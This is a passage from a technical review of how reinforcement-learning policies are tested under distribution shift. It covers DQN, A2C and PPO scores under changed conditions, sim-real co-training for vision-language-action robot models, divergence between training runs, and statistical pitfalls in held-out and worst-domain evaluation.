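With moving obstacles, for example, DQN's average success rate fell from 0.958 to 0.804. The lowest value was 0.660, the last was 0.912, and recovery took 91 of the 150 episodes. These figures give $Z_{\text{final}} = 0.83$ and a score of 0.84. The mean scores over five runs were:

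| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced view | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| New starting positions | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Rounded action scores | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| New reward scale | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

Each algorithm ranks first for at least one change. Testing only moving obstacles would make DQN look more than twice as good as PPO, while testing only a displaced view would put PPO well ahead. Averaged over the five changes, the algorithms hardly differ (0.65, 0.62 and 0.60). Wibowo and colleagues caution that several differences are small compared with the variation between runs. They also tested only one version of each change, so a larger displacement or faster obstacles could produce a different ranking.

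For the same performance after the shift, the score is higher if performance before the shift was higher. If two policies both average 0.5 after a shift, but one fell from 0.9 and the other rose from 0.3, $Z_{\text{final}}$ is 0.63 for the policy that got worse and 0.43 for the one that improved. The SAS therefore partly measures how good the policy was before the shift, which favours DQN in this experiment. The recovery target of 0.90 also favours DQN, because A2C and PPO averaged only 0.81 and 0.73 before the shift. Once their performance dipped, they had to exceed their earlier level to count as recovered.

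Wibowo and colleagues separately report the immediate effect of a shift, as the change in performance from the last episode before it to the first one after it. Each run's success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one episode can change it by at most 0.02. The reported changes, between −0.020 and 0.004, would therefore look negligible however large the immediate effect was. DQN's drop of 0.020 with new starting positions is the largest possible, and means that all five runs failed their first episode after the change. Testing frozen copies of the policy in many new episodes would measure the immediate effect far better.

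### A robot arm with new objects and starting poses

Tests on physical robots are slow and usually involve few trials. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on a real robot arm. A VLA or vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements. They trained two such models, OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, in three ways:

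1. Real-only training uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 20 to 50 human demonstrations per task.
2. SFT co-training adds 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task.
3. RL-Co starts with SFT on both kinds of demonstration, then continues with reinforcement learning in the simulator.

During the last stage, RL-Co minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}})$$

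where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{real}}$ is the set of real demonstrations. The second term keeps the policy close to behaviour that works on the physical robot while it practises in a simulator that looks different. When Shi and colleagues removed real demonstrations from both stages, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in only 6.3 per cent of attempts to pick up an object and place it in a bowl. These are the average success rates over four tasks, in per cent:

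| Model | Real-only | SFT co-training | RL-Co |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1 | 40.0 | 64.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 26.7 | 45.9 | 66.1 |

Shi and colleagues tested distribution shift on the pick-and-place task with $\pi_{0.5}$, where the three methods' success rates were closest under familiar conditions, at 71.9, 68.8 and 81.3 per cent. One test replaced the toy fruit and vegetables of the demonstrations with new kinds of object. The other moved the gripper's starting position by 5 cm in one of five directions and rotated it by 30 degrees. Success rates fell the most with real-only training in both tests. SFT co-training did better, and RL-Co had the highest success rate and the smallest drops.

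The comparison between RL-Co and SFT co-training does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because RL-Co also experienced many more simulated situations. Shi and colleagues addressed this with a control experiment on opening a drawer under familiar conditions. They collected simulated episodes from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, about as many steps as RL-Co used in total, and fine-tuned a model on them together with the same real demonstrations. This model succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for RL-Co. On pick-and-place, a similar control reached 75.0 per cent, much closer to RL-Co's 81.3 per cent. Interaction during training therefore seems to matter, but how much depends on the task.

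The reported uncertainties should be read with caution because they reflect only two test sessions with a single trained model. OpenVLA with real-only training succeeded in two of 32 pick-and-place attempts in each session, so its result is reported as 6.3 ± 0.0, but 64 attempts at that rate give a standard error of about 3 points. For $\pi_{0.5}$, RL-Co's 9.4-point lead over real-only training under familiar conditions has a standard error of about 7 points from the limited number of attempts alone. Neither figure includes variation between training runs, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

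### Differences between runs, and the states used to compare them

Policies from different training runs can behave differently even when their returns match. Hussing and colleagues trained ten policies on each of 18 simulated control tasks and averaged the action KL over all pairs of runs. Standard training produced policies with high returns but very different behaviour. On a running task, one policy started with a small hop, another walked, and a third went from a medium hop into a larger jump, so testing one of them for failures tells a developer little about the other two.

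The QED method makes the policy more random wherever two value networks from the same run disagree. This reduced the divergence between runs by about a factor of 100 with little loss of return, but the strongest settings lowered return by about 5 per cent with one base algorithm and more than 10 per cent with the other.

A lower KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean that policies have become more alike, because randomness alone reduces it. If two policies choose from normal distributions with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their divergence is

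$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{(m_1 - m_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Making $\sigma$ ten times larger divides the divergence by 100, even if the means do not change. Hussing and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the policies' actions during episodes. This distance fell considerably, so QED did make the policies behave more alike. The same check is useful when comparing domains.

The choice of states matters just as much. Suppose a driving policy stays in its lane in clear weather, but in fog it occasionally drifts onto the shoulder and fails to steer back. If researchers record states only in clear weather and compare the policy's responses to clear and foggy images of them, the test includes no states on the shoulder, and the action KL may be close to zero. Including states from the foggy episodes would reveal the failure.

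Hussing and colleagues avoid this by pooling states from the test episodes of all ten runs. The equivalent for domains is to pool states from every domain and give each domain equal weight. Otherwise, a domain where the car soon crashes would count for less because its short episodes contribute few states. Training methods are still hard to compare on pooled states because each method produces its own set, and policies may get a low divergence just because they never leave easy states. A fixed set of states solves this, but Hussing and colleagues point out that it may include situations the policies never reach. Reporting divergence on both pooled and fixed states would cover both weaknesses.

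### Held-out domains that are not new

A domain can be absent from training and still lie well inside the training range. If a robot trains with friction coefficients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a test at 0.5 requires only interpolation, and success there is weak evidence that the policy will work at 1.5. Procgen's usual test has this limit because one generator produces both the training and the test levels. It is a good test of whether a policy has memorised its training levels, but not of whether it can handle a new kind of level.

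Raileanu and colleagues held out a continuous quarter of the wind directions, which is harder than holding out scattered ones. They describe this as a test of extrapolation, although training directions border the held-out quarter of the circle on both sides and no test direction is more than 54 degrees from a training one. Sonar and colleagues went further beyond the training range by testing with much stiffer doors. Testing at several distances from the training range is better still, because it shows where performance begins to fail.

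A held-out domain also stops being new once researchers use it to choose settings. Suppose six versions of a method are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the six scores will on average be 2.5 points above their true level. The choice of ConsistRoll's bonus weight had this weakness. Choosing settings on separate validation domains prevents this problem. Shi and colleagues similarly used success in the simulator, rather than on the real robot, to decide how long to train. For the checkpoints they tested, success on the real robot generally rose with success in the simulator, though not perfectly.

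### Too few runs for the worst domain

Many experiments in this field use three to five training runs. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two methods with five runs each has a standard error of 6.3 points. The ten runs that Fujimoto and colleagues recommend reduce this to 4.5 points, which is still too large to detect a difference of a few points.

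Noise distorts the worst-domain return and the return gap more than it distorts the average, because both are calculated from extreme values. Suppose a policy is equally good in ten domains, and each measured return has a standard error of 3 points. The lowest measured return will on average be 4.6 points too low, and the measured gap will be about 9 points instead of zero. Testing a method in more domains, or with fewer episodes in each, therefore makes it look less consistent even when it isn't. To correct for this, researchers can identify the weakest domain with one set of episodes and measure the return there with another.

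The worst-domain return should be calculated within each training run and then averaged over runs. Suppose one run earns 1 in domain A and 0 in domain B, and a second run earns 0 in A and 1 in B. Averaging over the runs first gives 0.5 in both domains, which makes the worst-domain return appear to be 0.5 and the gap appear to be zero. But a developer deploys a single policy, and each of these policies fails completely in one domain, so the correct worst-domain return is zero.
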